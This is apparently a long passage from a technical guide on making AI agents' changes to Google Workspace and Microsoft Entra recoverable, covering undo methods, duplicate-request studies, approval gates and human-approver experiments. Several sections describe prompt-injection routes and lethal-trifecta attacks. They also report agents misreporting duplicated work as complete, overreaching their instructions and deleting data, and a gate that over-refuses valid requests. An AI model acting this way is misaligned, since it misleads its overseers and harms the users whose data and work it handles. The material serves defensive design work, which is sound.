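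| Since the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody changed the file | Restored the old text | Restored the old text | Restored the old text |
| A colleague edited another paragraph | Erased the colleague's edit | Deferred | Removed the agent's edit and kept the colleague's |
| A colleague edited the same line | Erased the colleague's edit | Deferred | Deferred |

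The merge did best, but the tests used short text files and no simultaneous edits. A merge also doesn't account for meaning. If the agent wrongly changed a deadline from 60 days to 30, and a colleague then wrote "so submit your receipts every month" in another paragraph, the merge would restore the 60-day deadline but keep the advice, which no longer makes sense.

Similar problems appeared in Git, which programmers use to record versions of their files. The usual undo command worked after an ordinary save. But if a colleague had since saved a newer version, the command removed that one from the top of the history and left the agent's in place. During an unfinished merge of two lines of work, the command restored the files but lost the record that the merge was in progress.

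In SQLite, a small database program, deleting a table the agent had created also deleted a row someone had added to it later. The database then matched its starting state exactly, so a simple before-and-after comparison would have shown a perfect recovery.

Waghmare and Sufi's software used a conditional undo to avoid overwriting later changes. When reversing an update in SQLite, it restored the old value only if the row still held the value the agent had written. An organisation can apply the same condition to a group setting, or to a calendar event by using the version tag that Google returned after the agent's change.

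Reversing an individual change to a list is safer than restoring the whole list. Suppose 12 people can open a folder, the agent adds Dana by mistake, and a colleague then adds Omar. Restoring the list saved before the agent's change would remove both Dana and Omar, while deleting only Dana's entry would leave the correct 13 people.

### When a call times out

A saga assumes that each step either happened or didn't, but the agent's software can't always tell which. If a request to create a meeting times out, the provider may never have received it, or may have created the meeting but the reply got lost. If the agent repeats the request, the guests may get a second invitation.

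Sah, Sah and colleagues (2026), in *UndoBench*, measured how well agents cope with a lost reply. They ran each task twice under the same conditions, once normally and once with the reply missing, and calculated:

recovery rate = tasks completed in both runs ÷ tasks completed in the normal run

The agents completed 2,406 of 2,880 normal runs (84%) but recovered in only 1,124 of those 2,406 cases (47%). When the software simply repeated failed calls, 53% of trials produced a duplicate. The main study used two small Llama models, so the exact rates are a poor guide to current frontier models, but the gap between completion and recovery also appeared in an extension to larger commercial models.

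*Where Does Exactly-Once Live* (Li, 2026) tested nine more recent models in 25,930 runs on simulated services, including email, billing and support tickets. Most of the models checked whether a request had worked before repeating it. When a request had succeeded but the reply was lost, the six strongest models produced duplicates in 0.5% of runs, and two weaker models did so in 18%.

Checking for the meeting before retrying does not prevent duplicates if the original request is still in transit. Suppose an invitation request times out at 10:00. The agent looks at the calendar, finds no meeting and sends the request again. At 10:01 the original request arrives, and the guests get two invitations. The same six models produced duplicates in 56% of runs in which requests arrived late.

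Li proves that no agent can avoid this problem by checking alone. A lost request and a delayed one look identical at first, because in both cases the agent sees a timeout and then a calendar without the meeting. An agent that always finishes its task has to resend the request if the original is lost. Since it can't tell the two cases apart, it will also resend when the original is only delayed, and then both requests take effect.

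Waiting before checking solves the problem of late requests only if the provider guarantees a maximum delay. When every late request took 90 seconds to arrive, waiting two minutes before checking gave the right result in 99% of runs. When delays ranged from 40 seconds to two hours, waiting an hour did so in only 84%.

An out-of-date search result can also mislead an agent. Some of the simulated services showed new records only after a delay, as a search of sent mail might. When a reply went missing and the agent checked the records before trying again, it produced duplicates in 13.4% of runs with these services, compared with 0.8% with services whose records were up to date. The strongest models did better when they had no way to check, because they usually asked a person. In the simulation that person always knew the answer, but a real administrator might have to search the same records.

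### Request identifiers

A request identifier, or idempotency key, lets the service recognise a repeated request. The agent's software attaches a unique code to each request and reuses that code if it tries the request again. If the service has already carried out a request with that code, it returns the earlier result without repeating the operation.

Li compared services where few requests accepted an identifier with otherwise identical services where every request that needed one did. The figures below are the share of runs with a duplicate, averaged over four models:

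| Failure | Few requests accept identifiers | All accept identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| The reply is lost | 9% | 4% |
| The service reports an error after making the change | 21% | 6% |
| The request arrives late | 61% | 9% |
| A batch stops partway | 25% | 0% |
| The network delivers one request twice | 74% | 7% |

An agent cannot notice the last failure in time because it receives only an ordinary success message, so the request has to include the identifier from the start.

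Most of the remaining duplicates came from agents that omitted the identifier on the first attempt. When a request arrived late, none of the 432 repeated requests that reused the original identifier caused a duplicate. In two other cases the agent made up a new identifier for the second attempt, and both produced duplicates. The software around the model should therefore create the identifier and keep it fixed. When the software did this and services accepted identifiers everywhere, 99% of runs completed the task without a duplicate.

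Identifiers prevent duplicate changes only where the service supports them. Sah and colleagues attached one to every change, but only three of their 12 test tasks used a service that recognised it. Those three tasks had no duplicates, but the overall duplicate rate fell only from 53% to 45%.

Both suites offer a way to prevent duplicate invitations. Google's Calendar API lets a program choose a new event's identifier, so a repeated request with the same identifier fails instead of creating a second meeting. Microsoft Graph accepts a "transactionId" for the same purpose. A developer should check whether the agent's connector passes these values on. Some other changes are safe to repeat without them, such as adding Dana to a group, since a group lists each member only once.

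Automatic retries often cause trouble because they are hidden from the model. In Li's tests, software that silently repeated failed calls cut the share of fully correct runs from 72% to 50%. Developers should turn off such retries for any change that is unsafe to repeat. Promising the model more help than the software could give also made results worse. When a message from Li's software said it would check before repeating a request, GPT-6 Sol asked a person less often, and its duplicates from late requests rose from 50% to 71%.

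Agents are unlikely to tell users about duplicates. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate in Li's main experiment, the agent reported the task complete. Asking for every action to happen "exactly once" helps a little. It roughly halved duplicates in the cases where checking could reveal what had happened.

### Rewinding the agent's memory

Developers often save checkpoints of an agent's working text so that the agent can resume after a crash or return to a point before a mistake. Restoring a checkpoint restores the agent's earlier record but leaves the tenant unchanged. If the agent sent an invitation after the checkpoint was saved, the restored agent has no record of the invitation and may send it again.

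*ACRFence* (2026) describes a safeguard that sits between the agent and its tools and logs every irreversible call. After a restoration, a separate model compares each new call with the log. If the agent tries to resend a logged invitation, the safeguard returns the recorded reply without sending anything. If the recipient has changed, the safeguard blocks the call until a person or program explicitly starts a new branch of work. The comparison relies on a model's judgement, so it can presumably be wrong.

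A restored agent may also try to reuse a one-time permission, a problem that *Resume Means Resume* (2026) lists as "Authority Resurrection". If a manager approved one email to a client, restoring the agent to a point just after the approval should not let it send a second. The record of used approvals therefore has to stay outside the checkpoint.

The opposite mistake is to restore the tenant but leave the agent's notes unchanged. An agent whose notes still contain "Dana is now in the group" may skip adding her when it tries again. To prevent this, *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (Yu, Yao et al., 2026) restores the agent's environment and recent notes together, keeping only lessons that remain true, such as why the last attempt failed. This raised average success by up to 6.57 percentage points on three benchmarks of long tasks. Those test environments could be fully restored to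 an earlier state, which isn't possible for an office with outside guests.

### Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery

If an agent's software saved nothing, an administrator may still be able to use the provider's backups. Microsoft's daily directory backup, Entra Backup and Recovery, covers selected properties of users, groups and applications, as well as sign-in policies. Microsoft says it also covers agents' own Entra accounts. Petri's *Microsoft Entra Backup and Recovery Helps Organizations Restore Critical Identity Data* reports that the released version keeps seven days of history, up from five in the preview.

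An administrator starts with a difference report, which lists what has changed since a chosen backup. The administrator can then restore everything, one type of object, or up to 100 objects by their identifiers. Microsoft's documentation sets out what a recovery does with each kind of change:

| Change since the backup | What the recovery does |
|---|---|
| Someone edited an object | Puts back the old values of supported properties |
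| Someone soft-deleted an object | Restores it |
| Someone created an object | Soft-deletes it |
| Someone restored a deleted object | Soft-deletes it again |

The third row shows why a full restoration is risky. Suppose HR creates accounts for five new employees on Tuesday morning, and an agent puts the wrong department on 200 profiles that afternoon. If an administrator restores everything from Monday's backup, the departments are corrected but the five new employees lose their accounts. Restoring only the 200 profiles, selected by identifier, avoids this but takes at least two jobs, which must run one after the other.

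If someone changes the tenant after the difference report is generated, the recovery works from the latest state, so it may make changes that the administrator never reviewed. Office 365 IT Pros' *Low-Key Debut for Entra ID Backup and Recovery* (2026) notes that the preview's reports listed membership changes in dynamic groups, but that administrators could not export the reports for analysis.

Recovery from a backup can be slow. Microsoft estimates that loading a backup for the first time takes up to an hour in a tenant with 50,000 objects or fewer, and that recovering 500,000 changes takes up to 30 hours. For a single wrong value, restoring a copy that the agent's software saved is much quicker.

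If an administrator cancels a recovery partway through, the changes it has already made stay in place, according to Microsoft. Some profiles then have restored values while others still have their pre-recovery values. Microsoft also warns that there is no automatic way to undo a recovery. An administrator can work out what to correct from the audit log, which records each change.

The service has several gaps:

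- It can't bring back hard-deleted objects.
- Besides group owners and dynamic rules, it leaves out changes to a user's manager.
- It doesn't restore accounts and groups that an organisation manages on its own servers. Changes to these mostly appear in difference reports, but an administrator has to reverse them on those servers. Organisations can move some types of object to cloud management, after which the service can restore them.
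- It doesn't cover mailboxes, OneDrive or SharePoint.

Microsoft sells a separate product, Microsoft 365 Backup, for mail and files. In July, Microsoft (2026) announced that administrators could set the product's recovery window anywhere from three months to two years.

### Recovery in Google Workspace

Google's built-in recovery tools each cover one kind of object, such as deleted users, Drive files or calendar events. None of them compares the whole directory with its state on an earlier date or restores it to that state.

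An organisation that uses agents to manage a Google directory therefore has more reason to save its own copies of the directory data. A nightly script could export every group's settings, members and member roles, and the agent's software could save the current values just before each change. The nightly copy helps with mistakes discovered late, and the copy saved before each change includes edits made earlier that day.

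### Who can delete the backups

An agent should not have permission to delete or overwrite the backups that protect against its mistakes, because one error could then destroy both the original and the backup. An agent asked to clear out old files might reasonably include a folder of last month's exports. Hostile text in a document could also lead an agent to delete the backups before it changes anything else. William Baude recovered his lecture notes because Claude could not reach Dropbox's version history.

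Entra has this separation built in. According to Microsoft, no user or application can turn off, change or delete the backups, even with the highest administrator rights. An organisation that saves its own copies can use storage that lets the agent's software add files but not replace or remove them, and have the storage service delete old copies on a schedule.

Permission to restore also needs limits, because a recovery can overwrite a week of other people's work. In Entra, Backup Administrators and Global Administrators can start a recovery. An agent can hold the Backup Reader role, which lets it view existing comparisons but not start a recovery. It can then flag objects that look wrong and leave an administrator to restore them.

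## Deciding which actions wait for approval

An administrator can restore a directory from a backup but cannot recall a sent email, so some tool calls must be held before they take effect. An approval gate holds a call until a rule or a person approves it. If the gate holds too many calls, people start approving them by reflex, a problem that *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) calls "approval fatigue".

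### The gate, step by step

*No Decision Without a Record* (2026) uses one piece of software to decide whether a call may proceed and another to enforce the decision. The policy decision point compares each tool call with the organisation's written rules and returns "allow", "deny" or "require approval". The enforcement point wraps the tool, requests a decision before every call and applies that decision. The steps below combine this design with Waghmare and Sufi's five classes, which run from R0 (no effect) to R4 (irreversible).

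1. Resolve the call. The gate replaces names with permanent identifiers, looks up the members of any group, and counts the people the call would affect, including those outside the organisation.
2. Look up the class. A registry gives each tool a class for its broadest effect, along with rules for narrower forms of the call. The first rule that matches the arguments applies. Any tool missing from the registry is R4.
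3. Raise the class where necessary. A call that delivers content to outsiders becomes R4. A call that affects more than a set number of people, say 20, becomes at least R3. If the agent has read untrusted material earlier in the session, such as a stranger's email, any call that could send data out becomes R4 unless every destination is on an approved list.
4. Lower the class only if the software has saved the prior state and confirmed the copy. This makes up for the loss of the old values and nothing else, so it cannot cancel an increase from step 3.
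5. Decide. The gate refuses anything on a fixed list of prohibited actions, allows R0 and R1, and asks a person about the rest.
6. Record the call, the result of every rule, the version of the policy, and an identifier that links the record to the request.

Suppose an agent wants to change the description of a 12-member Google group. Google's log does not keep the old description, so the gate would require approval if there were no saved copy. If the software has saved the old text and read it back, the class drops to R1 and the change goes through. The agent then tries to email a new price list to the same group. Step 1 shows that three of the 12 members work for other companies, and step 3 classifies the email as R4. A saved copy cannot lower that class, because the price list would have left the company.

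Waghmare and Sufi's own software differs slightly at step 5, where it makes no decision for R0 and R1 and leaves the agent's existing permission settings in force. Their classes also do not account for the number of people affected, so an organisation has to set its own limit on that number.

The limit should apply to the whole session as well as to each call. Otherwise an agent could delete 40 accounts one at a time without reaching it. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (2026) describes similar rules, which allow at most three calls a minute and treat three identical calls within five minutes as a loop.

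### Why the gate sits outside the model

A developer could write the same rules into the agent's instructions with almost no effort, but the agent can lose them. *AI agents that do your work while you sleep sound great* (Goldman, 2026) reports that Summer Yue's instruction to ask before deleting email worked for weeks in a test inbox, but the agent's software later dropped it when shortening the record of the agent's work.

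Hostile text is a more general problem. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, argues that models are "inherently confusable" because they receive instructions and data as one stream of text with no boundary between them. David C doubts that anyone can fully prevent prompt injection attacks and recommends safeguards that contain no model and limit what the system can do. The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026) gives the example of a phishing email that gets an email-monitoring agent to download malware.

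*Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) states the advantage of an outside gate as a theorem. If the gate checks every call, always gives the same answer to the same input and contains no model, then nothing the model writes can cause a refused action to run. This conclusion follows almost directly from the conditions, and it does not show that the rules refuse the right actions. If the rules allow sharing with any employee, the gate will not stop an agent from sharing a file with the wrong employee.

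*Reason Less, Verify More* (Reddy, Challaram and Basu, 2026) tested whether gates also help agents finish their work, using a simulated airline. The airline's booking tools carry out any well-formed request, even one that its policy forbids. Google's directory is similar, since it checks only permission. In 78% of GPT-4o-mini's failed tasks, the database was wrong but no tool had reported an error.

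The researchers then added four checks. Each one read the database before a change and blocked the change if it broke a particular rule. GPT-4o-mini's success rate rose from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger repeat of the test found almost the same gain. GPT-5.2, a much stronger model, improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but the researchers didn't repeat that test. In one task, the customer gives false information to get a cancellation that the rules forbid. Agents handled it correctly in all 16 runs with the checks and in at most one of 16 without them.

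The four checks varied in accuracy. The cancellation check refused 161 calls, all correctly, but 40 of the baggage check's 42 refusals were wrong. An organisation should therefore review a sample of its gate's refusals as well as the changes it allows. The agent also may not find a permitted alternative after a refusal. In one task it kept getting the same refusal and failed all five times. A limit on identical calls would stop this kind of loop.

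A developer also has to decide what happens if the gate breaks. Reddy and colleagues let the call through when a check crashed, to avoid blocking valid work. The gate described in *Before the Tool Call* (2026) instead refuses every call if it cannot load its policy or confirm the agent's identity. Refusal is the safer choice for administrative changes, since a delayed deletion does far less harm than a mistaken one.

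Some systems block actions without asking a person. In *Sapien* (2026), a model writes a policy for each task from the user's request and the tools' documentation, before the agent starts work. The software returns any refusal to the agent, which can try something else. This spares the user many approval prompts, and hostile text that the agent reads later cannot change the policy. But a model still has to interpret the request. If a manager asks an agent to "remove inactive users", the model may write the policy using the wrong meaning of "inactive".

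### Leaving a tool out

The strongest setting is to withhold a tool entirely. If a model never receives a deletion tool, it cannot call it, so nobody can misclassify the call or approve it by mistake. The *Tools* section of the Model Context Protocol standard (2026) allows a server to list only the tools that the caller's scopes permit.

David C passes on the rule that when a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's level. Under this rule, an agent that reads email from strangers would have no tools for managing accounts. An organisation could still use that agent to record requests on a form with fixed fields, and give the account tools to a second agent that sees only the completed form.

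Removing a tool from the list is not enough if the agent can write and run its own commands, because it may be able to use its access token to call the suite's API directly. The organisation should also narrow the token's scopes and the account's role.

Withholding a tool from an agent means someone has to do the work by hand. That is little work for a purge tool but more for an everyday operation such as adding people to groups, where requiring approval makes more sense.

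### MCP's hints about risk

An organisation with hundreds of tools may not want to classify each one itself. It could rely instead on the four risk hints that Model Context Protocol (MCP) servers attach to their tools. In a March blog post, the protocol's maintainers explained what each hint means and what software should assume if it is missing (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

| Hint | What "true" means | Assumed if missing |
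|---|---|---|
| readOnlyHint | The tool changes nothing | False |
| destructiveHint | The tool may do more than add things | True |
| idempotentHint | Repeating the same call is safe | False |
| openWorldHint | The tool deals with outside people or systems | True |

The default assumptions are cautious, so software that follows them treats a tool without hints as dangerous. According to the maintainers, many servers supply no hints, and agents' software varies in how strictly it applies the defaults.

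A server can also mark a tool as read-only even though the tool deletes files. The standard therefore requires software to distrust hints unless they come from a trusted server. Even an accurate hint describes the tool, not the particular call, so it is the same whether an agent suspends one account or 40. People can disagree about what a hint should cover, as with the "non-destructive" label on Google's calendar update tool. The maintainers advise developers to use hints for convenience and to rely on "deterministic controls" for safety guarantees. A Model Context Protocol working group has been considering whether to let hints change while an agent is running.

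Waghmare and Sufi measured how well hints could replace their registry. They converted the hints into classes by these rules:

- A read-only tool is R0.
- Any other tool that deals with the outside world is R4.
- A tool that stays inside is R3 if it is destructive and R1 if it is not.

The comparison was possible for 481 of the 536 tools. The two labels differed for 118 of these (24.5%). The class based on the hints was higher for 85 tools and lower for 33. Some differences were unavoidable because no combination of hints produces R2 (compensable).

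Differences between the hints and the registry matter most when they change whether an action needs approval. If the gate requires approval from R2 upwards, this happens for 61 tools. Using the hints instead of the registry would add approval prompts for 41 tools and remove them for 20. The registry labels 14 of those 20 as irreversible, including ten that their servers mark as read-only. The registry's labels are themselves drafts, so the comparison does not show which source is right, but an organisation would get a noticeably different gate from each.

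### What the agent read earlier

A tool's risk also depends on what else the agent can do. The programmer Simon Willison calls one combination that makes data theft possible the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to untrusted text, and a way to send data out. The MCP maintainers describe an attack that researchers demonstrated by combining a malicious description in a Google Calendar event, a calendar server, and a tool that runs code on the user's computer. An approval gate that checks each call separately can miss such an attack because reading a calendar looks harmless.

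Waghmare and Sufi's software includes a "session guard" for this purpose. Once the agent has read any data, trusted or not, the guard raises to R4 every call that could send data out, unless all the call's destinations are on an approved list.

To test the guard, the researchers applied it to 2,158 recorded runs from two benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ²-bench, all from a single model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Of these runs, 949 contained planted hostile instructions and the other 1,209 had no interference. The attacker succeeded in 47 runs, and the researchers could link 29 of those to a particular action. They then counted how often different rules would have paused the agent.

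| Rule | Pauses in 1,209 harmless runs | Attack actions held, of 29 | Harmless successes with no pause, of 770 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold only severe actions | 1,087 | 9 | 312 |
| Hold every change, allow every read | 1,895 | 18 | 118 |
| Session guard | 1,904 | 29 | 119 |
| Session guard with saved copies | 1,903 | 29 | 120 |

The guard held 11 more attack actions than the read/write rule, with only nine more pauses. It held those 11 because it treated visiting a web page as a possible way to send data out. An agent can put private text in the address it requests. When the researchers counted web visits as ordinary reads, the guard held only 18 attack actions.

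All 11 cases came from a simulated Slack, where the guard also paused harmless runs more often than the read/write rule (47 times against 34). In the simulated office workspace, both rules held all nine attack actions, and the guard paused harmless runs slightly less often (24 times against 28). An organisation whose agents cannot visit web pages might therefore see little difference between the two rules.

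Both rules would have interrupted people often. The guard averaged about 1.6 pauses per harmless run, and only 15% of the harmless runs that had succeeded would have finished without a pause. Saved copies removed only one of the 1,904 pauses, because they applied only to additions to private files, and only one such addition in the harmless runs met the conditions.

A replay cannot show what would have happened after a pause, because the recording continues even where a real agent might have given up or tried another route after a refusal. All 29 attack actions were held for approval, but nobody reviewed them, so the result does not show how many attacks would have been prevented. The researchers also classified the benchmarks' 106 tools themselves, and different choices would have changed the counts, as the treatment of web visits did. Claude 3.7 Sonnet dates from early 2025, and current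 models may behave differently.

### Scoring a plan by its weakest step

Kang and colleagues' POLAR, published in October, tries to work out before each call how the agent could undo it. A person first describes how each tool's changes can be reversed, using five types of relation. Each type gives a step a score between 0 and 1:

| Type | Relation | Score for the step |
|---|---|---|
| T1 | Another tool reverses the change exactly | *w* |
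| T2 | The tool can reverse its own change while a condition holds | *w*, or 0 if the condition fails |
| T3 | Another action makes up for the change at a known loss | *w* × (1 − loss) |
| T4 | The change uses something up for good | 0 |
| T5 | The change reaches an outside person or system | 0 |

Here *w* is the person's confidence in the description, and the loss is a number from 0 to just under 1. POLAR searches for a sequence of actions that would undo the planned changes and gives the sequence the score of its weakest step:

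plan score = minimum of the step scores

It refuses the call if the score is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete sequence.

Suppose an agent plans three changes when a contractor leaves: tightening a group's posting setting, suspending the account and transferring the files. With invented but plausible weights, the calculation looks like this:

- The same tool can put the group setting back as long as someone saved the old value, so the step is T2 and scores 0.99.
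- Reactivating the account makes up for the suspension but does not recover missed mail. With *w* = 0.95 and a loss of 0.10, this T3 step scores 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855.
- Transferring the files back may lose their folder arrangement. With *w* = 0.90 and a loss of 0.10, it scores 0.90 × 0.90 = 0.81.

The plan scores 0.81 and passes. If the person had put the loss from the file transfer at 0.12, that step would score 0.792 and POLAR would refuse the plan, so a small difference in judgement can change the result. Adding a farewell email to the contractor's private address would reduce the score to 0. But repeating the plan for 40 contractors would leave the score unchanged, because the score is that of the lowest-scoring step, regardless of how many people are affected.

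Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on airline, retail and telecom tasks from τ²-bench. Average task reward, on a scale from 0 to 1, rose in only eight of the 18 combinations of model and domain. The four weaker models gained 0.11 to 0.18 on airline tasks. The two stronger models scored lower in five of their six combinations, and on retail tasks gpt-oss-120B fell from 0.455 to 0.213. Most of the refusals there were for returns and exchanges, which POLAR treats as outside effects even though they can be exactly what a customer asked for.

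Even the airline gains may not come from the search for an undo. In one variant, the researchers kept only exact inverses (T1). No airline tool has one, so the gate refused almost every change. The primary model's reward still rose by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. Refusing nearly everything may have stopped a weak agent from making mistakes. The benchmark also measures completed tasks, not prevented harm, so it can't show whether POLAR made the agents safer.

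A low score is probably a better reason to ask someone than to refuse. POLAR can be set to ask the user for consent, but the researchers' records were too incomplete to compare this with outright refusal.

### Offboarding 40 contractors

Suppose a project ends and a manager asks an agent to offboard the project's contractors from the company's Google Workspace. The agent must make six changes to each account: suspend it, revoke outside applications' access, remove it from the project group, transfer its files, transfer its secondary calendars and delete it. All six affect access or are hard to reverse, so a gate that judged each call separately would require approval every time. The company could instead approve the work in stages.

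| Stage | Day | Changes | Approval | Way back |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| List the accounts | 0 | 0 | None | None needed |
| Lock out one contractor | 0 | 3 | Administrator | Reactivate the account, reconnect applications, restore the group role |
| Lock out the other 39 | 2 | 117 | Administrator | As above |
| Wait | 3–30 | 0 | None | As above |
| Transfer files and calendars | 31 | 80 | Administrator | Transfer them back, using a saved list |
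| Delete the accounts | 35 | 40 | Second administrator | A super administrator can restore them until day 55 |
| Check for problems | 49 | 0 | None | As above |

The agent reads the directory, which the gate allows without approval, and lists the 42 accounts labelled as contractors on the project. For each account, the list shows the permanent identifier, the end date of the contract, group roles, any administrator rights, calendars owned and any legal hold. The manager notices that two of the contractors have taken permanent jobs and removes them from the list, which leaves 40.

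In the trial, an administrator approves the first three changes for one contractor, and the agent's software saves the old group role and the list of connected applications before it acts. Over the next day, the administrator checks that the contractor is locked out and that colleagues can still open the files. The administrator may also find that a weekly report has stopped because it ran under the contractor's account.

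On day 2 the administrator approves the same three changes for the other 39 accounts. The agent works through them in groups of about ten and stops if any result differs from the plan. The company then waits four weeks before deleting any accounts. It keeps paying for 40 licences, but an administrator can reactivate anyone who is still needed, with no deadline. This wait is therefore more useful than the 20 days after deletion, when accounts are harder to restore.

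**Transfer and deletion.** The files and calendars move to named colleagues on day 31, because deleting the account would otherwise delete the secondary calendars too. Over the next four days, the new owners confirm they have what they need. A second administrator, who did not start the job, then approves the deletion. Cybersecurity Dive quotes official guidance that recommends human approval wherever "the cost of error is high" and gives deleting critical records as one example. The company can enforce the second approval through its own approval gate or, for the actions Google's multi-party approval covers, through that feature.

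On day 49, the agent makes a last check by asking each project manager whether anything is missing. The 20-day window closes on day 55, so this leaves enough time even for a slow restoration of five days. Until day 55, the company should keep at least one suitable licence free and avoid reusing the 40 usernames. Google also requires the administrator who restores a user to choose an organizational unit, the part of the directory that the account belongs to, so the list from day 0 should include each person's original unit.

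### 240 prompts or four approvals

If every call needed a prompt, making six changes for each of 40 contractors would produce 240 prompts. Answering them would take 80 minutes at 20 seconds each. The staged plan needs four approvals, which would take 40 minutes in total even if each took ten. Administrators can also spot an unusual entry more easily in a table of 40 people with their contract dates than in separate prompts, which might each show only an address and the word "suspend".

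Staging also controls the order of the work. An agent that asks about one call at a time might finish all the work on the first contractor before starting on the second. Someone could then approve a deletion on the first afternoon, before anyone has had time to notice that a file is missing.

Batching is risky because a single wrong approval affects many people. If the manager had overlooked the two new employees, one click on day 2 would have locked them both out, along with everyone else on the list. A mistake in the rule that produced the list, such as a wrong project code, could make every entry wrong. Individual prompts would limit the damage from each click, but they would not necessarily catch the mistake. If an administrator sees six prompts about the same employee and none shows the contract date, the extra prompts don't make the mistake easier to notice.

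The order of the stages reduces this risk. A wrongly suspended employee will probably complain the next morning, more than a month before the deletion. A contractor on long leave might not complain, so a lack of complaints during the wait does not prove that the list was right.

The company can reduce the risk further by requiring a separate approval, outside the batch, for any account with administrator rights, a legal hold or a sign-in since the project ended. Each approval should cover only the saved plan for its stage and expire when the stage ends. Because nobody needs the deletion tool before day 35, the company can withhold it until then, so that a careless approval at an earlier stage cannot lead to a deletion.

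## What human approvers catch and miss

The staged plan for the 40 contractors relies on administrators noticing mistakes in what they approve. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) tested how well people do this with a simulated assistant. The assistant still carried out 40% to 60% of the actions that went beyond participants' instructions, depending on how the approvals worked, nearly always because the participant approved them.

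### A simulated day of 18 actions

Yan recruited 113 people in the United States who do not work in the software industry and had each supervise an assistant through one fictional day of email, calendar changes and a trip to the airport. The assistant proposed 18 actions, described in plain language with the amount, recipient or data involved. Eleven were necessary for the day's tasks, such as booking a ride to the airport. The other seven went beyond those tasks, such as permanently deleting an old work timesheet. Participants were not told which actions were necessary.

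Yan compared three designs:

- **Approve each action.** 34 people allowed or denied all 18 actions.
- **Model review.** Claude Sonnet 5 had judged every action in advance. It let eight through and sent ten to the 44 people in this group, including all seven that went beyond the tasks.
- **Standing rules.** 35 people began by choosing "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never" for each of four kinds of action: spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information. Five actions fitted none of these and ran automatically.

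| | Approve each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overreaching actions blocked | 59.6% | 53.9% | 39.6% |
| Prompts per person | 18 | 10 | 10.9 |
| Time per person, including setting rules | 142 seconds | 120 seconds | 129 seconds |

After statistical adjustment, standing rules blocked 20.1 percentage points less overreach than approving each action (95% interval 8.1 to 32.1). The gap between standing rules and model review was 14.5 points, but it was no longer statistically significant after Yan corrected for multiple comparisons.

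The rules had little effect because participants set 114 of the 140 to "ask", which left the decision for later. They set 16 to "never" and ten to "automatically". The 35 participants faced 245 overreaching actions in total. "Never" rules blocked 31 of these, and "automatically" rules let 15 through. The assistant asked about the other 199, and participants approved 133. These explicit approvals accounted for most of the 148 overreaching actions that the assistant carried out in this group.

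The share of prompts that people approved varied a good deal by action:

| Overreaching action | Approve each action | Model review | Standing rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call the airport to confirm the flight | 88% | 84% | 100% |
| Add $12 travel insurance | 35% | 50% | 61% |
| Permanently delete an old work timesheet | 35% | 36% | 59% |
| Read recent bank transactions | 35% | 41% | 65% |
| Post publicly about the trip | 21% | 30% | 48% |
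| Buy a $25 lounge pass | 32% | 39% | 61% |
| Read private messages | 35% | 43% | 74% |

People with standing rules approved every one of these more often than the other groups did. This could be partly because anyone who had chosen "never" got no prompt, which left the more permissive participants to answer. That cannot be the whole explanation, because the assistant still carried out 60% of all 245 actions, including those that nobody had to approve. Yan's data do not show why, but perhaps people who had just written rules felt that they had already taken care of safety.

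Participants' earlier answers poorly predicted what they approved. Before the simulated day, Yan asked each person about similar actions. In 56 cases, a participant who had answered "never" later received a prompt about the matching action, and in 24 of those cases the participant approved it. Participants in all three groups also reported feeling in control, so an organisation cannot judge an approval system by asking its users whether they feel in control.

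### How far the result carries over

No real money, files or messages were at stake, and the session took about 11 minutes. People may take more care with their own bank account. But they may also pay less attention when errors are rare, and seven of the 18 actions in the session were wrong, far more than an approver would normally see. In SABench, agents overstepped in about 4% of the runs in which they completed a clear request.

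The blocking rates also depend on which actions count as overreach. Nearly everyone approved the call to the airport, and many people would be glad of it. Excluding that call, the group asked to approve each action blocked 68% of the remaining overreaching actions.

Yan first assigned people to the three designs at random, then recruited more people only for the standing-rules group to even out the numbers. The original random sample had only 16 people with standing rules, but the gap between standing rules and approving each action was slightly larger in that sample, at 25 points. The designs also differ in several ways at once, so the experiment compares whole systems and cannot isolate the effect of writing one's own rules.

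None of this research tested administrators, who know more about groups and licences than the public does. It does suggest that a rule that only requires the agent to ask first adds little protection. All the private-information actions went beyond the tasks, so a "never" rule would have blocked them without interfering with the tasks, but only ten of the 35 people chose it. They could not have known in advance that the tasks didn't need those actions. An organisation often can know which actions its agents don't need. For example, it knows that no agent needs to purge a deleted account, so it can refuse that call outright.

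For less clear cases, Yan suggests narrower rules. If a user keeps approving messages to one colleague, the software could offer to approve messages to that colleague automatically while still asking about new recipients. For a reversible action, it could show a short countdown during which the user can cancel.

A rule also works only if the software recognises the calls it covers. Yan built a separate program that uses a model to sort tools into categories based on their descriptions. In a simulation, "never" rules based on the program's labels missed 14% of the tools they should have stopped.

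### Why people stop reading

Yan's participants answered at most 18 prompts, so they had little time to get tired. People who use agents for work answer far more. Zhong and colleagues examined 290 public reports, not all of which describe actual harm, and found that the user's review, or the lack of one, was a contributing factor in 105. Of those 105, 80 involved a user who had let the agent act without asking, and 31 involved a prompt that hadn't given the user enough information to judge. Some involved both. One user turned off protection against deletion so that an agent could clear out duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90% of the project.

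Those reports show how approvals fail but not how often. Two studies asked users directly. In one, *Options, Not Clicks*, Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026) surveyed the 16 people who were about to test Conleash, their software for approving tool calls. Only three said they read prompts carefully, while 13 used "Always Allow" just to make prompts go away.

Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Let the Agent Do It?*, interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed 115 more, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could pick several answers:

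- 47.7% said they read requests carefully.
- 33.6% skimmed them.
- 20.6% approved by default.
- 33.6% had become less careful over time.

People tend to overstate how careful they are, so approvers probably check less carefully than they report. Time pressure also makes them less careful. One interviewee, describing a job due in three hours, said, "I'm not going to read anything."

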